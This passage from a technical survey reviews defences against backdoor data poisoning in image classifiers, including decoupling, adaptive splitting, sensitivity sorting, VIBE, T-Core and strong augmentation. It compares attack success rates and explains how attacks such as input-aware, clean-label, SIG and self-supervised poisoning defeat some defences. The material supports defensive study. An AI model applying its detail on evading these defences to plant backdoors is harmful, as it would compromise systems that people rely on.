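| Steps 1 and 2 with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34% / 5.12% | 82.30% / 6.24% | 81.15% / 7.08% | 81.81% / 5.43% |
| The same, then final layer tuned on the clean pool | 78.94% / 4.02% | 78.78% / 3.70% | 78.51% / 5.87% | 77.44% / 1.44% |

The self-supervised extractor provides most of the protection. With a supervised extractor, the later steps add almost no protection, because the features already link the trigger to the target class and the poisoned images have low loss.

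Before the whole network is fine-tuned, accuracy is about 82%, compared with 91% to 92% for the full method, because the extractor has not yet adapted to the ten classes. Part of the remaining 5% to 7% attack success is probably ordinary error, which would account for about 2 percentage points at this accuracy. Tuning only the final layer on the clean pool reduces attack success slightly but lowers accuracy by three to four points. The full method is more accurate because it also learns from the suspect images.

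### Failures in the 2023 re-test

Gao and colleagues repeated the defence with six attacks on four datasets. Refool, the one attack not yet described, adds a faint reflection, as if the photograph had been taken through glass. VGGFace2 is a set of face photographs, of which they used 30 classes. The table gives the attack success rate after the defence:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset | VGGFace2 subset |
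|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Blended | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.7% |
| WaNet | 0% | 0% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Refool | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Label-consistent | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |

The defence failed completely in four of the 24 tests, and clean accuracy does not reveal these failures. On CIFAR-10, the model that the input-aware attack fully backdoored scored 91.6%, within the 90.6% to 92.3% range of the five protected models. The defence reduced accuracy most on GTSRB, where defended models averaged 90.8%, compared with 97.4% for undefended models.

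A defense's success against one kind of varying trigger does not carry over to another. Huang and colleagues had tested a different "dynamic" attack, which draws its triggers from a distribution instead of fitting one to each image. That attack succeeded only 0.4% of the time against the defense.

### Does fitting the final layer let the backdoor in?

Gao and colleagues blame step 2, which trains the final layer on the whole poisoned dataset. If the final layer learns the trigger there, poisoned images will have a low loss and enter the clean pool with their false labels. Step 4 then trains the entire network on those labels. The next split is based on the network's losses, so the error can reinforce itself, which would explain why most results are close to either 0% or 100%.

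Some evidence supports this account. Under the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues report that the "split rate" of poisoned examples in the clean pool peaked at 9.2%, compared with 1.1% for their own method. It is unclear whether the 9.2% is a share of the 2,500 poisoned images, which would be 230 images, or of a pool of 25,000, which would be about 2,300. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned images for their patch attack.

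Zhang, Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025). They froze a clean extractor pretrained on STL-10 and trained a three-layer classifier on its features, using poisoned data from CIFAR-10, a different photograph collection. The BadNets attack succeeded 92.21% of the time and the Blended attack 89.12%. The extractor had not been trained on either trigger, but its features carried enough information for the classifier to learn the backdoor.

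In these experiments, the poisoned images did not form a clear cluster of their own, which weakens the inference from Huang and colleagues' plots. A two-dimensional plot shows the main differences between images, but a classifier can use a faint signal spread over hundreds of features.

Fitting the final layer on all the data cannot fully explain the backdoor, though, because the defence does this in every test and usually succeeds. In Huang and colleagues' ablation, BadNets succeeded only 5.20% of the time after this step, even with ordinary cross-entropy. Their classifier was smaller than the three-layer one, and their extractor had trained on strongly distorted versions of the poisoned images, which may have taught it to ignore the patch. The backdoor probably gets in when both the final layer is fitted to false labels and the features clearly represent the trigger.

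Longer self-supervised training might give the extractor time to learn a backdoor trigger. Huang and colleagues trained the extractor for 100 epochs and Gao and colleagues for 1,000. Both tested a Blended attack with a random-noise overlay on 30 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded 0.16% of the time in the shorter runs and 100% in the longer ones. The choice of classes and the noise may have differed too, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. Measuring attack success immediately after step 2, with the same data and different numbers of epochs, would test whether training length matters.

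### Replacing the final-layer step

Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić keep the self-supervised features but sort the images differently. They fit a separate probability model to the features of each labelled class, then flag images that fit another class better than their own or fit no class. They train a classifier on the remaining images, then relabel the images that clearly belong to another class and fine-tune on them. Training on a patched ship relabelled "ship", for example, teaches the network to ignore the patch. The probability models still depend on the given labels, so most images in each class must be clean.

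VIBE, from Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, does without the two pools. It treats each image's true label $l$ as unknown and the given label $y$ as a possibly corrupted version of it, and fits the given labels by maximising

$$\sum_i \ln \sum_l p(y_i \mid l, x_i)\,p(l \mid x_i)$$

VIBE starts with self-supervised training on the poisoned images. It then alternates between inferring the true labels, under a constraint on how many images each class should receive, and updating the network to predict them. The deployed classifier uses only $p(l \mid x)$, so the other factor can account for the attacker's relabelling. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports an attack success rate more than 12 percentage points lower than the best rival defence's. For clean-label attacks, VIBE first groups images by their nearest neighbours in feature space and discards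 the most distant group if it is far enough from the others.

### Poisoning the features without labels

All of these methods assume that self-supervised training on poisoned images yields safe features, but Saha, Tejankar and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) that it may not. They added a patch to a small fraction of the images in an unlabelled dataset, and models trained on it with common self-supervised methods later misclassified many patched images as the target category. Huang and colleagues excluded such attacks from their scope, arguing that the attacker has to control the training process, but this attack changes only the images.

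Random cropping helps explain how this can work. If an attacker adds the patch to real cat photographs, one crop of a photograph may contain the patch while another contains the cat's face. SimCLR trains the extractor to give the two crops similar representations. Cropping can therefore tie the patch to cat features, even though it also stops the extractor from using the patch to match copies.

Later attacks used triggers that were harder to see or designed to survive the distortions. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) describes CTRL, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies instead of a visible patch. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) lists further attacks, including CorruptEncoder, which implants a backdoor by poisoning a small portion of the unlabelled images. It concludes that training without labels is not inherently safe.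 In the data-poisoning scenario of *DEFUSE* (2026), the attacker knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning.

The VIBE paper notes that these attacks usually succeed less often than attacks on supervised training, and that some require access to the training process. An attacker who cannot use false labels also has to obtain suitable images of the target class. But the decoupling defence has no obvious way to stop an attack that works. The patched cat images would have correct labels and, unless the attacker had distorted them heavily, would probably have a low loss, so step 3 would put them in the clean pool.

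An attacker can also implant a backdoor through the suspect pool, because step 4 learns from its images. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) tested existing attacks on semi-supervised learning with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. DeHiB, which poisons images from classes other than the target, failed because the learner did not assign them to the target class. This supports the decoupling defence's treatment of mislabelled images, but the paper concludes that an attacker should poison images from the target class instead.

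Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, propose PatchSearch, a defence for the unlabelled stage. They train a model on the poisoned data, use it to search for poisoned images, remove those they find, and train again. PatchSearch targets patches, so it offers less assurance against a trigger spread over the whole image.

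### Starting from a ready-made extractor

A defender can use someone else's pretrained feature extractor instead of learning features from the poisoned dataset. This also skips the longest part of the computation. VIBE can start from CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, or DINOv2, which learned from images alone. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to help separate poisoned images from clean ones.

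In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a small classifier on top of a clean extractor learned both the BadNets and Blended backdoors, so a clean extractor is not a defence by itself. Freezing the extractor can also disable defences that work when the whole network is trained. With a clean extractor, the classifier learned BadNets images about as fast as clean ones, and Blended images more slowly. When Zhang and colleagues applied anti-backdoor learning to BadNets-poisoned GTSRB data in this setting, none of the 392 images it isolated were poisoned. Accuracy fell from 77.51% to 46.70%, and the attack still succeeded 64.92% of the time.

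Their own method, T-Core, looks for clean examples instead of poisoned ones:

1. Choose a few images per class that stay in the class's main group, and keep the same neighbours, in layer after layer of the network.
2. Unlearn these images while training on the rest. Other images whose loss ends up high probably resemble them, so add those to the trusted set.
3. Use the trusted set to find which of the extractor's channels are safe to keep.
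4. Train the classifier on the trusted images and gradually admit more.

Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on extractors and seven on datasets, and report that it outperformed 14 existing defences. T-Core's first step assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in each class.

The third step is there because the downloaded extractor may itself contain a backdoor. Its publisher could have planted one, or a stranger could have poisoned its training images. The VIBE paper advises taking extractors only from trusted providers or training them with a method that resists poisoning. Two defences from 2026 instead work at test time. DEFUSE is designed to detect triggered inputs by reconstructing an image from its features and checking whether its meaning has changed. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also protects extractors that are already trained.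 Neither defence removes the backdoor from the extractor, so the protection lasts only while the check is running.

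## Treating poisoned labels as noisy labels

An image of a ship with a trigger patch and the label "cat" is mislabelled, and large datasets contained mislabelled images long before attackers began planting them. Methods for noisy labels (labels that are sometimes wrong by accident) often use the small-loss rule, which treats labels the model fits well as probably correct and the rest as suspect. The rule works because a network usually learns patterns shared by many images before it memorises individual errors. If an annotator accidentally labels one ship a cat, no other image supports that label, so its loss stays high.

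Poisoned labels are wrong in a consistent way. Every patched image supports the same link between the patch and "cat", so in ordinary training the loss on these images falls first. A defender who applied the small-loss rule during such training would keep the poisoned images and discard difficult clean ones.

### Which end of the loss distribution to suspect

The decoupling defence of Huang and colleagues can use the small-loss rule because its features form without labels, so false labels fit them badly. The suspect end of the distribution therefore depends on how the defender trained the model:

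| Training before the split | What happens to dirty-label poison | Suspect examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all labels | The network learns the trigger early | Lowest loss |
| Anti-backdoor learning's modified loss | The same, while clean examples stay near the threshold | Lowest loss |
| Features learned without labels, then a final layer fitted to all labels | The false label conflicts with the features | Highest loss |
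| Labels from a small trusted pool only | The network has seen few false labels | Highest loss |
| One ordinary epoch on all labels, starting from a model trained on trusted labels | The network learns the trigger almost at once | Largest fall in loss |

Learning features without labels does not guarantee that poison will have a high loss. Zhao and Wressnegger ran the decoupling defence on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, with 10% BadNets poison. The suspect pool held half the dataset but only 0.45% of the poisoned images. Nearly all the poison therefore ended up in the clean pool, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. They attribute this to the ordinary classes being hard to learn, which made the losses of clean and poisoned images overlap.

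A defender could notice this particular failure by counting labels. The clean pool of 50,000 images contained about 9,955 poisoned images with the same label, while an average class would have 250 images.

### Symmetric cross-entropy

Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both rank examples by symmetric cross-entropy. With $p$ again standing for the probability the model gives an example's label, it adds a reverse term to the ordinary loss, $-\ln p$ (cross-entropy). The reverse term swaps the roles of the prediction and the label:

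$$\ell_{\text{SCE}} = \alpha\,(-\ln p) \;+\; \beta\,C\,(1-p), \qquad C = -\ln \varepsilon$$

The swap requires the logarithm of the probability that the label assigns to each other class. That probability is zero, so the formula replaces it with a tiny number $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, $C$ is about 11.5. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, so the reverse term dominates. Here are the losses for an image that fits its label well and one that fits badly:

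| Example | $p$ | Cross-entropy | Reverse term | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat labelled "cat" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Patched ship labelled "cat" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 11.40 | 11.86 |

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extreme examples can stretch the range of losses and leave the patched ship's loss somewhere in the middle. The reverse term cannot exceed $C$, and its value for the patched ship is 99% of $C$. Badly fitted examples therefore form a narrow peak near $C$.

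This wider gap does not change the ranking of the images, because for any one model both losses fall as $p$ rises. Keeping the half with the lowest loss therefore selects the same images under either loss. The choice of loss affects a fixed-share split only if the defender also trains the model with it.

The two losses emphasize different examples during training. The cross-entropy gradient on the score of an example's label is proportional in size to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that label, so the gradient is about twice as large at $p=0.01$ as at $p=0.5$. The reverse term's gradient has size $C\,p(1-p)$, which is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Under the combined loss, the gradient is about 14 times as large at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.01$. The final layer therefore mostly improves its fit to labels that already have a substantial probability, and false labels remain badly fitted.

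Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the reverse term separates poisoned samples from clean ones and that the cross-entropy term makes the separation less clear. When they used only the reverse term in the decoupling defence, the defence isolated more of the poisoned samples, but the input-aware attack still succeeded 53.25% of the time, down from 83.23%.

Their own method, HARVEY, splits at a fixed loss value instead of a fixed share, so the scale of the loss matters. The midpoint of the reverse term always corresponds to $p = 0.5$ and needs no tuning. Replacing the reverse term with cross-entropy reduced accuracy under WaNet from 93.56% to 84.07%. But they set the cross-entropy threshold at 5.0, which corresponds to $p = 0.007$, so the drop may be due more to a poor threshold than to a poor loss.

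### Growing a clean pool from a few seeds

Gao and colleagues' adaptive splitting defence avoids both the slow self-supervised stage and the early fit to all the labels. It starts with a seed set of ten clean images per class and lets the clean pool grow as the model improves. The steps on CIFAR-10 are:

1. **Epochs 1 to 60: grow by class.** Put the 100 seeds in the clean pool and everything else, without labels, in the suspect pool. Every five epochs, raise the number of extra images taken from each class by ten, always choosing those with the lowest loss. By the end, the clean pool holds about 120 images per class.
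2. **Epochs 61 to 90: grow across classes.** Fill the clean pool with the 25,000 lowest-loss images in the whole dataset, whatever their labels.
3. **Epochs 91 to 120: run a test epoch.** Copy the model and train the copy for one epoch on the entire poisoned dataset, with labels. Put the 25,000 images whose loss fell least in the clean pool, and throw the copy away.

The defence repeats the split after every epoch, so an image that enters the clean pool by mistake can leave it later. The only exception is the seeds, which are fixed during step 1.

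Throughout, the main model trains on both pools with MixMatch, as in the decoupling defence. MixMatch penalises the squared difference between the label the model guesses for a suspect image and its prediction on a blended version of that image. The suspect pool is therefore useful only while the model's guesses are mostly right. If the model guesses "ship" for a patched ship, this trains it to ignore the patch. But a model that already links the patch to "cat" will guess "cat", which can strengthen the backdoor even though the false label is never used in training.

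Keeping the suspect images matters less when the split is accurate. Zhao and Wressnegger tried MixMatch in the last stage of HARVEY instead of discarding the suspect images. Attack success fell slightly (from 1.22% to 0.48% for WaNet), but accuracy rose for one attack and fell for three, and training took six times as long.

### How the test epoch rescues hard clean examples

After step 2, the model fits most clean images but not the poison. Some clean images also have a high loss, such as a frog photographed from an odd angle, and loss alone cannot separate them from a patched ship. Leaving them all in the suspect pool lowers accuracy, because the model would learn the most from their labels.

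The test epoch uses the fast learning of triggers that anti-backdoor learning also relies on. One epoch is enough for the copy to learn the link between patch and label, because thousands of images share it, but not enough to learn each odd frog. Suppose the probability of the given label changes as follows (these numbers are only illustrative):

| Image | $p$ before | $p$ after | Fall in symmetric cross-entropy |
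|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean cat | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.06 |
| Hard clean frog | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Patched ship labelled "cat" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 11.74 |

The loss on the easy cat image is already too low to fall much, and the loss on the hard frog image falls little in one epoch, so both images join the clean pool. The copy of the model has learned the backdoor, but none of its weights are copied back to the main model.

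Gao and colleagues counted how many of the 5,000 highest-loss clean images reached the clean pool in the last 30 epochs. Their method admitted many more than the decoupling defence did, while admitting similarly few poisoned images. When they added the test epoch to the decoupling defence, it needed 25 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 190 to reach over 91% accuracy with attack success below 4%.

### Results and sensitive settings

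With the same splitting shares throughout, the defence held all six attacks to a success rate of 1.7% or less on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, the ImageNet subset and the VGGFace2 subset. One of the six was the input-aware attack, which had defeated the decoupling defence on two of these datasets. An attack that relabels each class as the next one, giving it ten targets, succeeded 3.6% of the time. The defended model reached 93.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

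All three steps are necessary. Without step 1, the pools are close to random and the defence collapses. Without step 3, accuracy stays around 80%. The details of each step matter too:

- **Growing too quickly in step 1** lets in many poisoned images, especially from WaNet and the label-consistent attack.
- **Ignoring classes in step 1** fills the small pool with the easiest classes, and accuracy collapses.
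- **Keeping equal numbers per class in step 2** lets BadNets through at 20% poisoning. In the running example, a 20% rate would mean 14,000 images labelled "cat", 10,000 of them patched, so a quota for "cat" is hard to fill safely.
- **Training the copy for several epochs** lets it learn the hard clean images as well. Their loss then falls sharply, and they stay out of the clean pool.
- **Updating every layer of the copy** let poison into the clean pool when the poisoning rate was only 1%. Gao and colleagues update only the later layers.

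Low poisoning rates deserve more testing. At a 1% poisoning rate, Blended succeeded 3.9% of the time and WaNet 3.6%, more than twice as often as at 5%. The test epoch needs enough poisoned images for the copy to learn the trigger in a single pass. Gao and colleagues did not test poisoned sets nearly as small as the 75 images that can be enough for a patch attack.

Gao and colleagues tested adaptive splitting against two adaptive attacks. The first optimised a trigger so that poisoned images would produce small gradients, and therefore small falls in loss, on a model the attacker had trained on clean data. With a strong version of this trigger, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time against anti-backdoor learning and 99.9% against the decoupling defence, but only 1.2% against adaptive splitting. The second moved poisoned images close to the target class in feature space and succeeded 1.5%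 of the time against adaptive splitting. They think the triggers transferred poorly from the attacker's model to the one in training. An attacker who simulated the whole defence, including its changing data pools, would be a harder test.

### How clean the seeds must be

The seeds decide what the model learns first, so a poisoned seed can do more harm than any other poisoned image. Gao and colleagues replaced some of the 100 seeds with poisoned images and measured attack success:

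| Poisoned seeds | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 5.4% | 98.9% |

Accuracy was still above 93% in both failed runs, so it doesn't reveal the failure. Poisoned images all carry the target label, so four poisoned seeds out of 100 would make up four of the ten seeds for "cat". The early model then probably learns that the trigger means "cat" and gives other triggered images a low loss, so they are added to the pool as it grows.

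A defender therefore cannot draw seeds at random from the untrusted data. At 5% poisoning in the running example, 2,500 of the 7,250 images labelled "cat" contain the patch, so ten random draws from that class would include four or more poisoned images about 47% of the time. Inspecting the seeds helps, because nine in ten of the patched images visibly show something other than a cat. It helps much less against a clean-label attack, where the poisoned images do show cats. Seeds are safer if the defender photographs them or takes them from a source the attacker could not reach.

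The defense also fails with too few seeds. With one seed per class, the Blended attack succeeded 99.1% of the time and WaNet 99.7%. With five per class, the rates were 10.4% and 6.2%. The choice of clean seeds hardly mattered. Over five random draws of 100 seeds, average attack success was at most 2.2%.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a defender with no trustworthy images from the dataset itself could use seeds from a different one. They trained a model for ten epochs on 100 labelled ImageNet images and the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, froze the features, and fitted the final layer for one epoch to the labels of the whole poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. This starting model was about 52% accurate. The normal defence then raised accuracy above 92%, and the four attacks they tried succeeded between 2.4% and 3.5% of the time.

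This variant brings back the step that Gao and colleagues blame for the decoupling defence's failures, but runs it for one epoch instead of ten. The four attacks used to test the variant did not include the input-aware attack, so its weakest point remains untested.

### Sorting by sensitivity instead of loss

A defender can also sort images by how much their features change when the image does. Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), first train an ordinary model for a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor. They then rotate and skew each training image and measure

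$$\Delta(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(\tau(x)) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the model's feature extractor and $\tau$ is the transformation. A backdoored model represents a patched ship mainly by its patch. Rotation disrupts the patch, and the features jump back towards those of ordinary ships. A clean ship's features move less. The method needs no seed set. It trusts the 20% of images that change least, treats the 5% that change most as poisoned, and leaves the other 75% undecided.

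Chen, Wu and Wang use this split in two ways. D-ST trains a new model. It trains the feature extractor with labels only for the trusted images, and trains the final layer on the trusted images while slightly raising the loss on the poisoned ones. D-BR repairs the backdoored model by alternating one epoch of unlearning the poisoned images with one epoch of relearning the trusted ones. Unlearning alone steadily lowered accuracy, and relearning alone hardly weakened the backdoor. In tests of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, D-BR kept every attack's success rate at or below 0.76%, with an average accuracy of 92.42%. D-ST's highest attack success rate was 6.40%, against the label-consistent attack.

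D-ST did much worse when Zhao and Wressnegger tested it. On a ResNet-18, the input-aware attack succeeded 22.00% of the time, Blended 55.48% and WaNet 99.72%. On the smaller WideResNet-16-1, five of six attacks, even BadNets, succeeded more than 98% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger suggest that the small network had not learned the ordinary task well enough when the defence sorted the images. WaNet may also be difficult because its trigger is a smooth warp, which remains a warp when rotated.

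Which end of the scale is suspect depends on the transformation, much as it depends on the training method when sorting by loss. A rotation damages the trigger, so predictions change most on poisoned images, whereas they change least under transformations that leave the trigger working. Pu and colleagues found that most BadNets and Blended images were unusually stable under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to alter the model's prediction. Chen, Wu and Zhou describe a method that flags images whose predictions stay the same as their pixel values are amplified. Anyone who adds a new transformation has to find out whether it damages the trigger, and the answer may differ between a patch trigger and a warping trigger.

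### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to depend less on a model trained on the poisoned data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, for example, uses CLIP to help sort the images. Its tests cover eleven attacks, including two clean-image attacks, which fit the noisy-label idea well because they alter only the labels. The split and defence take under three minutes once the ordinary model has finished training.

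*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) selects a coreset rather than trying to recover every clean example. A coreset is a smaller set that should contain enough of the information in the clean data to train a good model. This approach suits the problem because keeping a poisoned example does more harm than discarding a clean one.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) steers the features of poisoned and clean images into different branches of the network during training. In one adaptive attack, the researchers made poisoned features resemble clean ones. The defence cut attack success from 80.84% to 1.90%, with 90.03% accuracy. Without the defence, the model's accuracy was only 75.58%, so disguising the poisoned features caused damage that a user would probably notice.

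### Why clean-label attacks fit the analogy badly

Huang and colleagues argue that poisoned images become outliers near their true class, but this applies only to dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack every label is correct, so a patched image of a cat is labelled "cat", and being near other cats doesn't make it an outlier.

Loss-based splitting can still catch the label-consistent attack, because its distorted cats tend to have a high loss. The test epoch then identifies them, because the copy quickly learns to use the patch. Adaptive splitting kept the attack's success rate at 3.1% or less across three poisoning rates and two strengths of distortion.

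This protection does not always hold. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the decoupling defence kept nearly all the label-consistent poison out of its clean pool. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, its suspect pool contained 50.46% of the poison, about what a random half of the data would contain. They report identical sorting figures for two different networks, which may be an error, but the attack succeeded 100% of the time on both.

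Chen, Wu and Wang trained a feature extractor on all the labels, including the poisoned ones, then tried to remove the backdoor by training the final layer to raise the loss on suspected images. This kept the success rate of every dirty-label attack below 1%, but two clean-label attacks still worked. The label-consistent attack succeeded 98.34% of the time and SIG, which adds faint stripes to images, 99.77%. Training the extractor with labels only for trusted images cut those rates to 6.40% and 0.00%, possibly because a clean-label attack mixes the trigger with the genuine features of the target class, so the final layer cannot suppress one without losing the other.

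SIG would be a useful test for adaptive splitting, but Gao and colleagues did not include it. Its stripes don't depend on making the cats hard to recognise, so a striped cat could have a low loss from the start and enter the clean pool in step 1, before the test epoch could expose it.

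## Augmenting images strongly enough to break the trigger

Strong augmentation randomly blends, covers or cuts up every training image, so the network trains on fewer clear examples of the trigger. It does not depend on poisoned images standing out from clean ones, and it needs no seed set and only a small change to the training code. However, it weakens backdoors more often than it removes them.

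### Four augmentations

Researchers developed mixup, cutout, CutMix and MaxUp to make classifiers more accurate. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested them as defences in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020).

Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be two training images, $y_i$ and $y_j$ their labels, and $\lambda$ a random number between 0 and 1. Mixup averages both the images and the labels:

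$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A wider version, k-way mixup, averages $k$ images instead of two.

Cutout blacks out a random box and leaves the label alone. If the mask $M$ is 0 inside the box and 1 elsewhere, the new image is $M \odot x_i$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. CutMix fills the box with the same region of a second image and mixes the labels by area:

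$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each side of the box is $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the matching side of the image, so the box covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image unless it extends past the edge.

MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. Borgnia and colleagues used four cutout copies of each image, so the network had to process all four to find the one with the highest loss.

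### One patched image under mixup and CutMix

Take the patched ship labelled "cat" from the running example, combine it with a clean frog, and set $\lambda = 0.7$.

With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends a patched image labelled "cat" with an unpatched image labelled "frog", and labels the result 70% "cat" and 30% "frog". The patch is still whole and in its corner, at 70% of its original strength. For any other $\lambda$, the strength of the patch and the share of "cat" change together, so the patch still accurately predicts the label.

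CutMix pastes a box cut from the frog image, about 18 pixels wide, over the ship. The patch stays at full strength if the box misses the corner and disappears if the box covers it. In both cases the label is again 70% "cat". When the ship image supplies the box instead, the patch reaches the frog image only if the box includes the corner. The network therefore trains on some mostly "cat" labels without a patch, and on some full-strength patches with only a small share of "cat" in the label, which makes the patch a less reliable predictor of "cat".

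How often the box covers the trigger depends on where the trigger is. Averaged over all values of $\lambda$, the box covers the centre of the image half the time, a corner one time in eight, and a patch at a random position about one time in three.

### Results against patches

Borgnia and colleagues put a 4-by-4 patch on CIFAR-10 images from one target class, kept the correct labels, and trained a ResNet-18. They then measured how often the network assigned patched images from one other class to the target class. They averaged these results over only four runs. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the test with 20 runs. Attack success rates were:

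| Augmentation | All 5,000 target images patched, 2020 | Same, 2021 | 500 patched, 2020 | Same, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

CutMix helped in every case, but much more in one paper than in the other. Mixup did nothing when every image in the class had the patch.

In the 2020 test with the whole class patched, CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, by repairing damage done by the attack. When every image of a class has a patch, the network can recognise the class by the patch alone. Turner and colleagues found that a model trained on such data misclassified the entire target class once the patch was gone, and losing one class in ten lowers accuracy by nine or ten percentage points. CutMix supplies pieces of the target class without the patch, so the network has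 to learn what the class looks like. With only 500 images patched, accuracy rose from 94% to 95%, which is a better guide to the effect of CutMix on ordinary data.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) ran a similar test with patches on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. CutMix reduced attack success from 69.89% to 25.80% for a checkerboard patch and from 79.68% to 25.62% for a Firefox logo. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and training took no longer. Pasting random noise into the images worked almost as well against the checkerboard (29.77%) but left the logo's success rate at 66.06%. Pasting in pieces of real photographs, as CutMix does, seems to protect against a wider range of patches than pasting in noise.

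These figures look much better than those of Gao and colleagues, who found that CutMix failed against most attacks. The labels probably explain part of the difference. In Borgnia and Geiping's tests, the patched images showed the target class, so the network could learn the class without the patch. It can't do that in a dirty-label attack, because the patched images show a different class. CutMix hides the trigger some of the time, but whenever the trigger is visible, the mixed label still includes the target class. Several of Gao and colleagues' triggers also covered the whole image.

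The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still cites the 2021 paper for the claim that mixup and CutMix dilute triggers, though the evidence for mixup is thin. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a Python toolbox, includes a ready-made version of CutMix, with an example that trains on a suspect dataset for 200 epochs.

### Is there really no accuracy trade-off?

Borgnia and colleagues' 2020 paper also tested a targeted attack called Witches' Brew, which has no trigger. The attacker slightly alters 1% of the training images so that the trained network misclassifies one particular test image. In the adaptive version, the attacker designs the alterations on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. The results on CIFAR-10, averaged over 20 runs, were:

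| Training | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

This table shows an accuracy trade-off, contrary to the paper's title. Mixup, CutMix and cutout lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time against each. MaxUp cut the attack's success rate to 20% but lowered accuracy by six points, which means about three-quarters more mistakes on ordinary images. It still did better than the noisier of two DP-SGD settings, under which the adaptive attack succeeded 40% of the time and accuracy was 81.62%.

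The adaptive attack worked less well against CutMix than the basic one. Borgnia and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot predict where the box will fall. But an attacker who knows about CutMix can use the basic attack, so 75% is the fairer estimate of the risk. The title's claim holds best for CutMix against patches on correctly labelled images, where accuracy hardly changes and attack success drops by more than half.

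### Adding noise to mixed images

*DP-InstaHide* adds random noise to mixup in order to obtain a mathematical guarantee. It averages $k$ images with equal weights and adds noise from a Laplace distribution to every pixel:

$$z = \frac{1}{k}(x_1 + \dots + x_k) + \eta$$

The guarantee uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. A procedure with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ when one example changes. Borgnia and colleagues prove that producing $T$ mixed images with noise of scale $\sigma$ gives

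$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

Mixing more images or adding more noise strengthens the guarantee, and producing more mixed images weakens it. An earlier theorem turns $\varepsilon$ into a limit on poisoning. Let $J$ be the attacker's average cost, a non-negative number that is lower the closer the trained model comes to what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes $l$ examples, then

$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \ge e^{-l\varepsilon} J_{\text{clean}}$$

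This is reassuring only when $l\varepsilon$ is small. With four-way mixup, a noise scale of 16/255 and 50,000 mixed images, the paper's sharper formula for $\varepsilon$ gives about 211. The bound for a single poisoned image is then $e^{-211}$ times the original cost, which is practically zero and rules out nothing. Drawing fresh mixtures for 40 epochs, the length of training in some of the experiments, would raise $\varepsilon$ to about 8,400.

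The theorem also assumes that the absolute differences between any two images' pixel values add up to at most 1. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values each and are usually much further apart than that, so the true $\varepsilon$ would be even larger. The proof covers the mixed images but not their labels, which get no noise, so it does not directly cover an attacker who changes labels.

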